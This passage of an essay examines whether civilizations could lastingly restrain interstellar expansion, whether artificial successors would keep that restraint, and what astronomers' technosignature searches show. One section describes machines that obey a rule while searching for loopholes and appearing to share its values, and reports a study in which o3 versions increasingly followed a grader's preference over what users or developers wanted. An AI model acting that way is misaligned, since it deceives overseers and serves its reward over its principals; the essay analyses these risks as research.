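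The first government to impose a ban also does not need to know how to make it permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another 20, and use those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After 17 stages, they would have ruled for 1.3 million years. If each stage has a 99 percent chance of success, they have an 84 percent chance of getting that far. A government that faced a 1 percent risk of losing power in every ten-year period would have only a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

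The difference comes entirely from the assumption that security keeps improving. In this example, the yearly risk of losing power has to fall from about 1 in 1,000 in the first stage to about 1 in 65 million in the last. MacAskill gives reasons to expect some improvement, such as better forecasting and an end to disruptive inventions, but these do not establish that the risk could fall that far.

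In a 2022 review, Hanson was more sceptical. He pointed out that computer software is immortal in principle, yet its values often change and it "consistently rots". Copies of the original would protect against accidental changes to the code, but software can also fail when the systems around it change, so the institution would have to preserve or imitate the old systems as well. Hanson also doubted that any single power would take over the world and impose its values, because he thought this would require one AI to improve far faster than all its competitors.

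MacAskill's later essay describes how a rule could last without a single ruler. Two countries could sign a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to enforce it. Each would need to inspect the other's AIs well enough to be sure they would enforce the treaty. A launch ban could last this way if every power able to launch took part.

### The opposite rule would last as well

None of these methods depends on what the rule requires. Error correction would preserve an order to settle every star as faithfully as an order to settle none, and the founders' stored minds could insist on either. Lock-in therefore makes lasting restraint possible without making a civilization more likely to choose it.

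Lock-in addresses only half of Hart's objection. It could explain why his Vegans never changed their minds, but not why nobody came from any other star. If ten civilizations each independently lock in restraint or expansion with equal probability, the chance that all ten lock in restraint is 1 in 1,024.

Once in force, a rule of restraint is less robust than a rule of expansion. Suppose that a lock on either rule has a 1 percent chance of failing in any million years. If a civilization relies on one lock to stay at home, that lock has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a billion years. An expanding civilization with 1,000 colonies, each with its own lock, would lose about ten colonies to other values every million years, but these failures would tend to stay local and it could easily found replacements. MacAskill adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever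 settles them first may hold them indefinitely. A failure of restraint can therefore become permanent.

Protecting a locked-in rule is also a reason to expand. Finnveden and colleagues advise storing copies across the Earth and eventually on other planets, and copies at other stars would be safer still. A civilization that locks in a complete ban on expansion gives up that protection.

### When the home star ages

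On a conservative estimate, the brightening Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in about 500 million years, so people who obeyed a rule never to leave the Earth would eventually die out. If the rule forbade only travel to other stars, they could still use the rest of the solar system, and Jupiter has enough hydrogen for a modest civilization to outlast the Sun. A civilization around one of the smallest red dwarfs would have even more time, because those stars shine for trillions of years.

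Surviving the death of its star would require a civilization to have advanced technology, however. Finnveden and colleagues warn that an institution that halts progress too early may be unable to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A civilization that can fuse ordinary hydrogen and move its whole population to the outer planets could almost certainly launch an interstellar probe. A ban on expansion that is meant to outlast the star's ordinary life therefore cannot depend on the civilization lacking the technology to break it.

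The founders could allow one exception, a move to a new star when the old one fails. If everyone moved and abandoned the old system, the civilization would still occupy only one. But the move would require a fleet of starships, which would give groups that disagreed with the rule an unusually good chance to go somewhere else.

### When a rival appears

Hanson expects that any power that came to dominate Earth would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. A civilization that had stayed in one star system might then face a rival with the resources of thousands of systems. It could survive without giving up its rule of restraint if defence is much easier than attack, but otherwise a ban it could not change might lead to its destruction.

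If the rule of restraint made an exception for rivals, a civilization could respond to one, but it would have little time. Suppose a rival 1,000 light-years away begins expanding towards it at half the speed of light. News of the expansion takes 1,000 years to arrive and the ships take 2,000, so the civilization has 1,000 years of warning. In that time it could settle nearby stars, but it could not catch up with a rival that already held a large region.

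The exception also makes each civilization's restraint depend on that of the others. If many civilizations follow the same rule, one that expands could cause its neighbours to expand, and they could set off others in turn. A false alarm would have the same effect. A civilization that reviews the evidence once a century makes 10,000 reviews in a million years. To have an even chance of avoiding a false alarm in that time, its chance of a mistake at each review must be no more than about 7 in 100,000.

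A rule with exceptions still counts as self-restraint as long as the civilization expands less than it could. Whether that civilization refutes the universal expansion thesis depends on what the exceptions allow and whether anything triggers them.

| Rule | Star systems occupied | Counterexample to universal expansion? |
|---|---|---|
| Never leave, whatever happens | One, until the civilization dies | Yes, if it lasts long enough |
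| Move only when the star fails, and abandon the old system | One at a time | Yes |
| Keep a backup at a second star | Two | No, although the Galaxy stays nearly empty |
| Expand if a rival appears | One until the alarm, then many | Only if the alarm never comes |

If a rule of restraint has to last 300 million years, a civilization around a young sunlike star would reach that mark billions of years before the star's death could trigger an exception. But a rival, or a mistaken report of one, could trigger an exception at any time.

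## Whether artificial successors would keep their makers' restraint

A rule that lasts 300 million years will probably outlive the species that made it. The species' successor, whatever later holds the civilization's decision-making power, could well be a machine. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomer Martin Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio argue that organic brains face limits of size and processing power that computers do not. They think machines may overtake humans within a century or two and then last for billions of years. If other species follow the same path, machines will make most decisions about whether to expand, and their makers' restraint will matter only if the machines keep it.

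### Machines without natural selection

Rees and Livio think that long-lived machines hardly deepen the Fermi paradox. Natural selection shaped living things to compete, but they expect machines to evolve without natural selection, and such machines "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". The machines might lead quiet, contemplative lives for a billion years.

If that is coherent, intelligence need not lead to expansion, but Rees and Livio don't explain why nearly all such machines would stay at home. They also conclude that we will not be able to understand the machines' motives, which makes contemplation as hard to predict as conquest.

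Their premise about selection is doubtful too. Selection acts wherever things copy themselves, the copies differ, and some of the differences affect how many further copies they make. Machines and software can meet these conditions as well as organisms can. A single machine that ran a whole planetary system and never copied itself would escape selection, but probes that copied themselves at thousands of stars probably would not, since each would have to adapt to local materials and wait years for messages from its nearest neighbour. Selection for expansion would therefore act mainly on machines that had already begun to spread. The absence of selection might help a machine stay at home, but it does not explain why the machine stayed there in the first place.

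### Rational advisers

According to Ivliev, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov argued in a Russian science newspaper in May 2026 that civilizations will delegate their most complex decisions to AI. Rational AI could then make large-scale expansion unattractive if the main motives for it are prestige, romance or other irrational wishes. In 1988, Rudolf Albrecht had suggested that the technologies needed for space travel might change people's motives for going, and that humans could end up as passengers in systems they had built.

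Popov's argument is plausible for a grand project with no practical use. But telling people that a starship will cost more than they think does not show that they are wrong to want one. If they value exploration for its own sake, a rational AI adviser should look for the cheapest way to explore, which might well be a probe. An AI that chose its own goals would no longer be an adviser, and its conduct would depend on those goals.

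### Cooperation and diminishing returns

Vallstrom (2024), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, starts from the opposite premise to Rees and Livio. He expects evolution to act on AIs that meet the conditions for it, and to favour cooperation among them as it often does among living things. In one of his examples, a forager gets lucky and brings back a large haul. The last part of the haul adds little to the forager's own well-being, so the forager loses little by sharing it and may get help in return on unlucky days. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters of large game succeeded on average only once in 37 days of hunting in the wet season.

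Vallstrom counts the benefit from resources x as having diminishing returns only if it grows no faster than any root of x, even the hundredth root. The logarithm meets this condition, and he cites studies in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Squaring or cubing a logarithmic benefit still gives diminishing returns, because powers of a logarithm also grow more slowly than any root. Cooperative AIs would need a good reason to do anything with as much impact as taking over a galaxy, and if extra resources bring so little benefit, they may not have one.

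But if a civilization's benefit is the natural logarithm of its energy use, the benefit keeps rising as energy use grows. Growing from humanity's present 10¹³ watts to the Sun's whole output adds about 31 units of benefit, and going on to 100 billion similar stars adds another 25, even though each extra star soon contributes almost nothing. Logarithmic returns therefore stop expansion only if something offsets the gain, such as the resources the journey takes, harm to others, or the difficulty of using a distant star's resources at home.

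Cooperativeness also might not stop machines from settling lifeless planetary systems, since nobody lives there to share with or to harm, and the machines might simply agree on who should settle each one. Vallstrom suggests that AIs could form groups that share information, so that no member repeats another's explorations. This would reduce the number of probes, but some member would still have to explore each system once.

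The evidence that wealth makes people more cooperative is mixed. Vallstrom cites a study in which wealthy people returned misdelivered money more often than poor people did. He also cites experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. Players reject unfair offers less often when the sum is larger, which he counts as greater cooperation. But when the other player can't refuse, people give a smaller share as the sum grows. In some experiments, people also become more willing to lie as the stakes rise. None of these studies involves machines or resources on the scale of a star's.

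Vallstrom also disagrees with Haqq-Misra and Baum. He regards unsustainable growth, like climate change and nuclear war, as a cooperation problem that evolving societies should generally learn to solve. On his account, collapse explains little of the silence, so restraint has to explain more of it if civilizations are common.

He tentatively argues from the silence that if old AIs probably exist and have developed morally, their failure to colonize everything suggests that we should not aim to do so either. This argument is not evidence that restrained AIs exist, because it assumes that they do.

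### Ivliev's case for quiet backups

Ivliev draws the opposite conclusion from the same silence, that old civilizations with advanced machines probably never arose within reach of us. His argument depends on a threshold he calls "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry", which a civilization crosses when AI can design, run, repair and extend its industry beyond the home planet with little help from living beings. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this threshold.

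Interstellar expansion may look too expensive before the threshold, but afterwards probes cost very little, and Ivliev sees good reasons to send some. They could preserve knowledge and genomes in case of a disaster at home, study living planets up close, and keep options open for later. He accepts that rational AI might reject prestige as a reason to expand, but he answers Popov that "rationality is goal-relative", so the same AI might still send probes as a backup. If each successful probe built two or three others, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

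This is a strong objection to the idea that rationality alone would stop every machine from expanding. Civilizations with different values would all have to decide against expansion, and Ivliev suspects that rational AI might sharpen differences in values instead of removing them. But his argument requires only that some civilizations send probes, so it does not show that any particular successor would abandon its makers' restraint. His reasons for sending probes also apply only to machines whose goals benefit from a presence elsewhere. A machine that values untouched planetary systems would count each backup placed in one as a loss.

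### How many archives are enough?

A small example shows how much depends on the details of a goal. Suppose a machine has only one aim, to keep an archive of its makers' knowledge from being lost. It can store copies at several sites, and each site has an independent 1 percent chance of failing during the period that matters. With n sites, the chance of losing everything is

0.01ⁿ.

| Sites | Chance of losing every copy | Reduction in risk from the latest site |
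|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | – |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 100 million |

Vallstrom gives the general formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for the chance that at least one of n independent safeguards works, and uses it as an example of diminishing returns that may bear on colonization. The fourth site reduces the risk by only about one in a million. Yet a machine whose only goal is to preserve the archive will build it, then a fifth and a sixth, because each one helps a little. The goal is bounded because the chance of success can never exceed 100 percent, but it sets no limit on the number of sites.

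A cost changes this. Let V be the value of the archive and c the cost of a site in the same units. The machine builds the nth site only if

0.99 × 0.01ⁿ⁻¹ × V > c.

If a site costs a billionth of the archive's value, the machine stops at five sites. Ivliev is right that cheap probes make backups attractive, but for a goal like this one, making sites a million times cheaper adds only three more.

The drawback of adding sites must also affect the machine's goal. If that goal is only to preserve the archive, the energy used by another site matters only if it could protect the archive better in some other way. The danger from the sites themselves would matter, however. If each new site has a one-in-ten-million chance of turning against the others and destroying every copy, the machine should stop at four, because a fifth would add more risk than it removed.

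So far, all the sites could be in the home system, but they would then share some dangers, such as a war that destroys everything around the star. Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 1 in 100,000. With three sites at home, the total chance of losing the archive is about 1.1 in 100,000. A fourth site at home reduces that by about 1 in a million, while a site at another star, with its own independent 1 percent chance of failure, reduces it by about 11 in a million. Shared dangers therefore give a cautious machine a reason to place a site at another star, even though its goal has nothing to do with growth.

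A longer period does not require many more sites. Suppose each site has a 1 percent chance of failing in any century and the machine replaces lost sites before the next century begins. Seven sites with no shared dangers would keep the chance of losing the archive in a billion years to about one in ten million. If each site were at a different star, the machine would have expanded into only seven systems.

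### Other goals

A machine whose goal was to have as many archives as possible would have no such stopping point, because every star that supplied more resources than it took to reach would help it add more.

It is disputed whether most other goals also favour gathering resources, as the idea of instrumental convergence suggests. In 2024 the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined what rational agents would tend to choose if their desires were selected at random. Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and give it more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources. This weakens the case that almost any machine would try to take over the Galaxy. It weakens Ivliev's case less, because an archive at another star leaves less to chance and gives more choices later.

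Some machines might accept a result that is good enough, which decision theorists call satisficing. If the machine only needs a 99.99 percent chance of saving the archive, two independent sites will do. But this goal gives it no reason to prefer two sites to 2,000. In the book Superintelligence, Bostrom warned that a satisficing AI might choose the plan that maximizes its chance of success, because that plan also meets the standard and happens to be the first one it considers. Satisficing allows restraint but doesn't require it, so a designer who wants restraint would have to add a preference for small plans.

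A machine that discounts the future may find slow probes not worth sending, as impatient civilizations do, but the result depends on how it discounts. Vallstrom notes that humans, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically. In the simplest hyperbolic formula, a benefit B after t years is worth

B / (1 + kt).

Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a benefit t years away by 1 + kt. If k is 0.01 a year, a benefit 10,000 years away must be 101 times as large as an immediate one to be valued equally, compared with about 10⁴³ times at a constant discount rate of 1 percent a year. A machine that discounted the future as its makers do could be impatient about next year and still care about the distant future.

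A direct prohibition on leaving, by contrast, applies whether or not leaving would be worthwhile. If the rule forbids the machine to launch anything to another star, the machine stays at home even when that endangers the archive. If its goal is instead that nobody should ever leave, it has a reason to chase anyone who does and perhaps to keep patrols around neighbouring stars. The prohibition therefore has to apply to the machine's own acts, including building or helping other machines that would leave.

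| What the machine aims at | Would it use a second star? | Would it try to fill the Galaxy? |
|---|---|---|
| As many archives as possible | Yes | Yes |
| One archive, as safe as possible, with no costs that matter to it | Yes | Probably, since each site adds some safety |
| One archive, weighed against costs | If shared dangers at home outweigh the cost | No |
| One archive, safe enough | Only if the home system cannot meet the standard, or by chance | Not necessarily, but nothing rules it out |
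| One archive, with later benefits discounted | If the trip is short or the discount is mild | Unlikely |
| Any of these, with a ban on launching or helping others launch | No | No, as long as it obeys |

Real successors might have many aims at once, and a single unbounded aim could be enough to make them expand if nothing held it back. This could easily happen with Rees and Livio's contemplative machine. One star may be enough for it to think about a fixed set of questions, but if it aims to understand as much as possible, it has a use for more computers and a closer look at other worlds.

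### How restraint could pass to a machine

Restraint is most likely to last if the successor shares the value behind it. Suppose the makers stayed at home because they wanted other planetary systems to remain untouched, and the machine wants this too. If no rule covers a case, such as a telescope that would orbit another star for only a century, the machine will consider whether the telescope would disturb the system. It will also want any machine that replaces it to share this value. But the value could still drift, or a persuasive argument could change the machine's mind.

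A successor might instead obey restraint as a rule while wanting something else. A machine that wants to protect its archive but is forbidden to launch probes has a reason to look for plans the rule does not cover. It might give a probe design to a faction not bound by the rule, or build a new machine without it. Until it found a good enough loophole, it could look exactly like a machine that valued restraint. Lock-in methods could preserve the rule's wording for a very long time, which would also give the machine that long to search for gaps.

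The makers might also fail to pass restraint on at all, because their reasons for it do not apply to machines. People who live for 80 years may stay home because no voyage would end in their lifetime. A machine could lie dormant for centuries, which Ivliev considers one of the main advantages of probes over crews. Williams (2023) points out in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?* that robots would also avoid the hazards of sending living people on a voyage lasting many generations. If the makers stayed home only because the trip was too long and dangerous, their restraint could end without anyone deciding to end it.

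Ecological restraint could disappear in the same way. A species that depends on a living planet has to limit its use of that planet to survive. Rees and Livio note that electronic intelligences would need neither liquid water nor an atmosphere and might even prefer zero gravity, so a damaged biosphere need not threaten them. Waste heat and finite materials would still limit a machine's growth at one star but would not give it a reason to avoid other stars. Artificial successors also may not inherit their makers' fear of self-replicating probes. A machine that can copy itself might regard a probe as a relative, although it would have the same reason as its makers to fear a rival.

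The preference for compactness should be stronger in artificial successors. Ćirković's city-states stay small because distance delays communication, and the same delay would seem longer to a machine that thinks faster than a person. If it thought a million times as fast, exchanging messages with the nearest star, which takes over eight years, would seem to take more than eight million. This would be a good reason to keep its thinking in one place, but not a reason to keep its archives there.

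### What the training of present AI systems suggests

Present AI systems show, on a small scale, how traits that nobody chose can spread through training. Developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a system's outputs and the training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, to this process. Let z measure how strongly an output shows some trait, and let w be the factor by which training makes that output more or less common. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average trait as

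Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together, and w̄ is the average of w.

Suppose half of a system's plans gather more resources than they need, and these plans succeed slightly more often. If each round of training increases their frequency relative to the other plans by 10 percent, their share rises from 50 to 52.4 percent after the first round and exceeds 99 percent after 50 rounds. This can happen even if the grader never rewards gathering resources for its own sake. If wasteful plans scored worse, thrifty plans would become more common in the same way.

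*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports a simulation of this effect. A very simple agent chose from a fixed set of actions and was rewarded only according to each action's hidden quality. The actions also had a trait that did not affect the reward but was correlated with the hidden quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, as the equation predicted.

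The simulation also showed that a trait cannot become more or less common if no action displays it. No AI system can launch a starship during training, so training cannot select directly for or against launching one. It can only affect more general habits, such as thrift or gathering resources, and nobody knows how a machine would apply those habits when it could reach another star.

Training may also produce machines that obey a rule without sharing the value behind it. *Physics of RL* describes a simplified mathematical model in which a system can either learn separate behaviours that score well or reason about how to get a high score. The second strategy, reward-seeking, works in many tasks, so more varied training makes it more likely to dominate. In the model, enough variety lets it do so even if it is very rare at the start.

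*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested OpenAI's o3 for reward-seeking. The experimenters took four versions from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing while its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose preference it followed. Later versions followed the grader's more often.

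If a successor had this tendency, it might restrain itself only as long as it expected a grader to reward restraint. A restrained civilization would then have to keep a trustworthy grader running for millions of years, or find a way to make the machine value restraint for its own sake. But the o3 result comes from one training run without the safety training that developers normally add, and the model was choosing between what people wanted and what graders wanted in the present. The result does not show that advanced machines will seek reward forever, let alone cross interstellar space to protect it.

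There is equally little evidence that AI systems become cooperative on their own. Vallstrom notes that language models generally cooperate because the text they are trained on shows people cooperating. But in one of the studies he cites, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated, Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only weakly and GPT-4o did not. These models are now well behind the best systems, but the differences between them suggest that cooperation depends on how developers build and train a model.

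Training could still make restraint nearly universal. If every civilization had to build its machines by similar methods, and those methods reliably produced modest goals, this would explain why we see no signs of expansion without requiring civilizations to agree on restraint. But similar methods could just as well produce machines that gather resources wherever they can.

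## What slow-growth civilizations would look like to astronomers

A civilization that limits its growth still uses energy, and it may also pollute its air or light its cities at night. Astronomers could look for these technosignatures, which are signs of technology visible from afar. In 2009, Haqq-Misra and Baum advised astronomers to search for slow-growing and collapsed civilizations. Haqq-Misra has since tried to work out what such civilizations would look like, using the future Earth as a model.

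### Ten futures for the Earth

Haqq-Misra and colleagues built their ten scenarios for Earth in a thousand years by listing combinations of broad features and discarding those that made no sense. Resources could be scarce or plentiful, power could belong to one person, a few, everyone or nobody, and society could be hierarchical or not, which gives 16 social systems. Five features of technology, such as how far it overlaps with living nature and how many worlds it occupies, can combine in 360 ways, so the initial list had 5,760 combinations.

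A single ruler, for example, does not fit a society without a hierarchy. The researchers used Anthropic's language model Claude to draft arguments for and against such pairings, then checked them and corrected some errors. Merging similar cases left ten scenarios. For each, they worked out where people live, how they meet needs such as food and safety, and what farms, cities, satellites and gases this would involve.

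| Scenario | Population | Growth per year at the end | Most noticeable signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Brother is Watching | 30 billion | 0.12% | Industrial gases, city lights, radio and laser beacons |
| Wild West | 100 billion | 0.26% | Industrial and farm gases |
| Golden Age | 10 billion | None | Industrial gases |
| Living with the Land | 400 million | None, after a collapse | Almost nothing |
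| Transhumanism | 40 billion | None | City lights and a radio beacon |
| Sword of Damocles | 200 billion | 0.35% | Very high levels of industrial gases |
| Restoration | 4 billion | None, after a collapse | Almost nothing |
| Ouroboros | 30 billion | Alternates between growth and collapse | Industrial and farm gases |
| Deus Ex Machina | 200 trillion | 0.98% | Machinery covering Mars and Venus |
| Out of Eden | 30 billion | None | Settlements over most of Mars and the Moon |

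Three of these societies stopped growing without a collapse. Deus Ex Machina is the only one that grows at close to the 1 percent a year that Kardashev assumed, and the only one where anyone intends to expand to other stars. Its artificial intelligences have left the Earth to humans and built over much of the solar system, but even they use only about a billionth of the Sun's output.

Haqq-Misra and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions from how often a feature appears in the ten scenarios, because the scenarios are constructed futures and not forecasts. Nine include radio leakage, but this does not mean that 90 percent of real civilizations leak radio waves. Similarly, the single scenario with an expanding civilization does not imply that a tenth of real civilizations expand.

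Some results follow directly from the assumptions. Every scenario fixes energy use at 75 gigajoules per person per year, roughly today's average, so total energy use can grow only if the population does. This excludes a small population with enormous computers, which is close to what Ćirković's city-states might become. The method starts from human needs, and the researchers doubt that it could be extended to a million years.

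They nevertheless suggest that every scenario except Big Brother is Watching might last for geological ages without much change. Deus Ex Machina could do so only if its growth stopped, because at 0.98 percent a year its energy use would reach the Sun's total output in about another 2,100 years.

### What telescopes could see

In three scenarios, the Earth's air has the same composition as before people began to farm, so its spectrum would look the same too. The compositions match because Haqq-Misra and colleagues set the gases to their pre-agricultural levels, assuming that the people of Transhumanism clean up their pollution and that those left on Earth in Deus Ex Machina and Out of Eden produce none. The result still shows that a planet can look untouched while its inhabitants have advanced technology.

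It also shows that a clean atmosphere is a poor sign of restraint, because the fastest-growing civilization has one. Golden Age has stopped growing, yet its air contains about three times as much nitrogen oxide as ours. A spectrum reveals how a civilization treats its planet, which may have little to do with whether the civilization is growing.

In a 2025 paper on observing strategies, Haqq-Misra and colleagues asked which instruments could detect each scenario from about 33 light-years away. They began with the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope NASA hopes to launch in the 2040s to photograph at least 25 potentially habitable planets. Burning fuel releases carbon dioxide and nitrogen dioxide together, and the telescope might detect raised levels of both in seven scenarios (up to eight, according to the paper's abstract). Astronomers would still have to rule out natural causes.

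It may not be able to detect pollution at levels as low as ours. An earlier study found that a telescope with a 15-metre mirror would need about 400 hours to detect nitrogen dioxide at the Earth's present level. A six-metre mirror, at the lower end of the planned range, collects less than a sixth as much light.

LIFE, a proposed European mission, would observe longer infrared wavelengths, where it could detect chlorofluorocarbons (gases once common in refrigerators) in five scenarios. Radio telescopes could detect the deliberate beacons in the Big Brother is Watching and Transhumanism scenarios, but would be very unlikely to detect stray signals from the others.

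To see what is happening in Deus Ex Machina or Out of Eden, astronomers would need pictures of a planet's surface. A telescope at least 650 times as far from the Sun as Earth is might take them, using the Sun's gravity as a lens. A picture 128 pixels across would take about three days, and one 512 pixels across 33 years. For Living with the Land and Restoration, the two societies that settled down after a collapse, probably only a visiting spacecraft could provide convincing evidence.

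### Civilizations that come and go

In another sequel called *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026) estimated how much of the thousand years each civilization would spend active. In their model, a civilization starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or a random disaster strikes, lies dormant for some decades, and starts again with part of the original stock.

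Each scenario ran 200 times with slightly different numbers. Seven of the ten scenarios collapsed in every run. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapsed, and Transhumanism avoided collapse in about two-thirds of its runs. The civilizations were active between 38 and 100 percent of the time.

The inputs largely determine these results. Golden Age and Out of Eden use up no resources and face no disasters, so they cannot collapse. In six other scenarios, the initial stock of resources runs out within a thousand years even if no disaster occurs. Sword of Damocles has enough resources for 1,600 years but faces a 0.5 percent risk of disaster every year, so it has less than a 1 percent chance of reaching the end without one.

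The 38 percent figure is for the Living with the Land society, and simple arithmetic reproduces it. The society starts with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years before its first collapse. After each collapse it is dormant for 100 years, then restarts with 60 units, which last 24 years. It is therefore active for 384 of the thousand years, or about 38 percent.

Blanco and colleagues acknowledge that they chose such values for consistency and did not derive them from observation. Some choices are odd. The people of Living with the Land use simple tools and crafts, and the original scenario describes them as sustainable, yet the model gives them the fastest resource use of all ten scenarios. Technology in the model also grows without using extra resources. The simulations therefore cannot test Haqq-Misra and Baum's claim that fast growth is unsustainable.

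Blanco and colleagues suggest that the sky may be silent because civilizations are active only some of the time. The effect in their scenarios is too small to explain the silence. If 1,000 civilizations were each active 38 percent of the time, about 380 would be active now. Even if all of them followed the later cycle of the Living with the Land scenario, with 24 active years in every 124, about 190 would be active now.

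Pollution can also outlast the people who caused it. CFC-12, a common chlorofluorocarbon, lasts about 140 years in the Earth's air, and carbon tetrafluoride, another industrial gas, lasts about 50,000. Satellites in high orbits may stay there for tens of thousands of years. Intermittent activity can therefore hide many civilizations only if they are dormant nearly all the time and leave little behind.

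### Searches for waste heat

Every civilization gives off heat, even one that cleans its air. A Dyson sphere that absorbed much of its star's light and had a temperature between 100 and 300 kelvin would glow most strongly at wavelengths of about 10 to 30 micrometres, in the mid-infrared. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at wavelengths up to 22 micrometres, and most recent searches use its data.

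The search of 100,000 galaxies that found no Type III civilization was part of the Ĝ survey, led by Wright and colleagues. Griffith and colleagues reported in 2015 that none of the galaxies turned more than 85 percent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared for that share to exceed half, and dust heated by young stars can also produce that radiation.

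If the survey would have caught every civilization using more than 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight, we can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 33,000 galaxies like those surveyed has one. But the survey would have missed a civilization that had enclosed a billion of its galaxy's 100 billion stars. Kipping's bound on self-spreading probes, by contrast, applies whether or not they give off detectable heat.

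Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, looks for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and found seven with an unexplained infrared glow. All seven are red dwarfs, and the glow was 7 to 17 percent of each star's light.

Young stars often have discs of warm dust that glow in this way, so Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) examined the seven stars and three similar ones in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper. They found that all ten were ordinary, mature red dwarfs, which made young discs an unlikely explanation but left the glow unexplained.

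Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope have now explained two of the cases, candidates D and E. At the relevant wavelengths, WISE cannot separate objects closer together than about 6 to 12 arcseconds. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports that Webb's much sharper images show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere that fitted the earlier data would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so it could not produce light that far from the star. The galaxies' spectra confirm that they lie billions of light-years beyond the stars.

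Archival data suggest the same for most of the other candidates. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) compared each star's exact position with the centre of its infrared glow and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images.

| Candidates | Evidence by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| D and E | Webb found background galaxies |
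| G | Radio observations found a background galaxy with an active nucleus |
| B and C | Archival data show significant contamination |
| A | A nearby radio source suggests contamination |
| F, H and J | Marginal signs of contamination |
| I | No obvious sign |

Candidate I's clean result is weak support for a Dyson sphere, because the same archival checks also found nothing wrong with D.

In the original search, Suazo and colleagues expected few such coincidences. They estimated that any one star had about a 12 in a million chance of having a suitable galaxy behind it. They applied those odds only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longest wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that some stars may be in that group only because a galaxy behind them supplied the infrared light. Applying the same odds to all five million stars gives about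 60 cases, but this is an overestimate because other checks would have removed some of them.

Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the search will provide little evidence about civilizations that use modest amounts of energy. The inhabitants of Deus Ex Machina use a billionth of their star's light, tens of millions of times less than the share that made these red dwarfs stand out. Zackrisson and colleagues also describe the project's earlier limits on partial Dyson spheres as relatively weak, except for spheres that cover most of their star, because dust can look like a partial sphere.

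These null results count most heavily against civilizations whose energy use keeps growing in their home systems. A civilization that started with our energy use and increased it by 1 percent a year would be using a tenth of a sunlike star's output in less than 3,000 years. If it then stayed at or above that level for a million years, it would be conspicuous for nearly all of its history.

### Restraint or absence

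We should expect to see no large energy users in the sky if civilizations restrain themselves or if there are no civilizations. Suppose someone assigns the probabilities below to three possibilities before seeing the results of these searches. For simplicity, suppose too that the searches have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing if civilizations restrain themselves, and the same chance if there are none.

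| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of finding nothing | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many civilizations, some using vast amounts of energy | 40% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Many civilizations, all restrained | 20% | 99% | 33% |
| No other civilizations | 40% | 99% | 66% |

Restraint rises from 20 to 33 percent, which can look like support for it. But absence rises in the same proportion and is still twice as likely as restraint. In symbols, with R for restraint, A for absence and E for the null result,

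P(R | E) / P(A | E) = [P(R) / P(A)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | A)] = (20/40) × (99/99) = 1/2.

More searches of the same kind could almost eliminate the first hypothesis without changing the odds between the other two.

A more sensitive search could change the odds. One version of the restraint hypothesis might predict detectable industrial gases on one habitable planet in ten. If that version were true and the Habitable Worlds Observatory examined 25 habitable planets, the chance of finding no such gases would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7 percent. If there were no civilizations to find, the chance would be 100 percent. Finding none would therefore shift the odds against this version of restraint by a factor of about 14.

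A defender could reply that restrained civilizations clean their air, as in Transhumanism. Their technology would be "indistinguishable from nature", a phrase Haqq-Misra and colleagues quote from the novelist Karl Schroeder. The null result would then be consistent with the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would no longer make the prediction that could have distinguished restrained civilizations from an absence of civilizations.

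The search for life could also shift the odds between restraint and the absence of other civilizations, even if it finds no technology. If most of the 25 planets were inhabited, it would be harder to argue that we are alone because life rarely begins. Restraint would become more likely relative to absence, but so would the idea that civilizations destroy themselves early. If all 25 were lifeless, absence would become more likely.

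### Observations that would favour restraint

Finding industrial gases on another planet, with no detectable waste heat from its system, would show that ours is not the only industrial civilization. The planet's inhabitants would probably not be newcomers like us, who have not yet had time to expand. Suppose each of the observatory's 25 planets is five billion years old and has had one industrial civilization, at a random time. If such civilizations last 1,000 years, the chance that any of them is active now is about 1 in 200,000. If they last 100 million years, it is about 40 percent. Finding one in such a small sample would therefore be good evidence that industrial civilizations last a long time, unless short-lived ones keep reappearing on the same planets.

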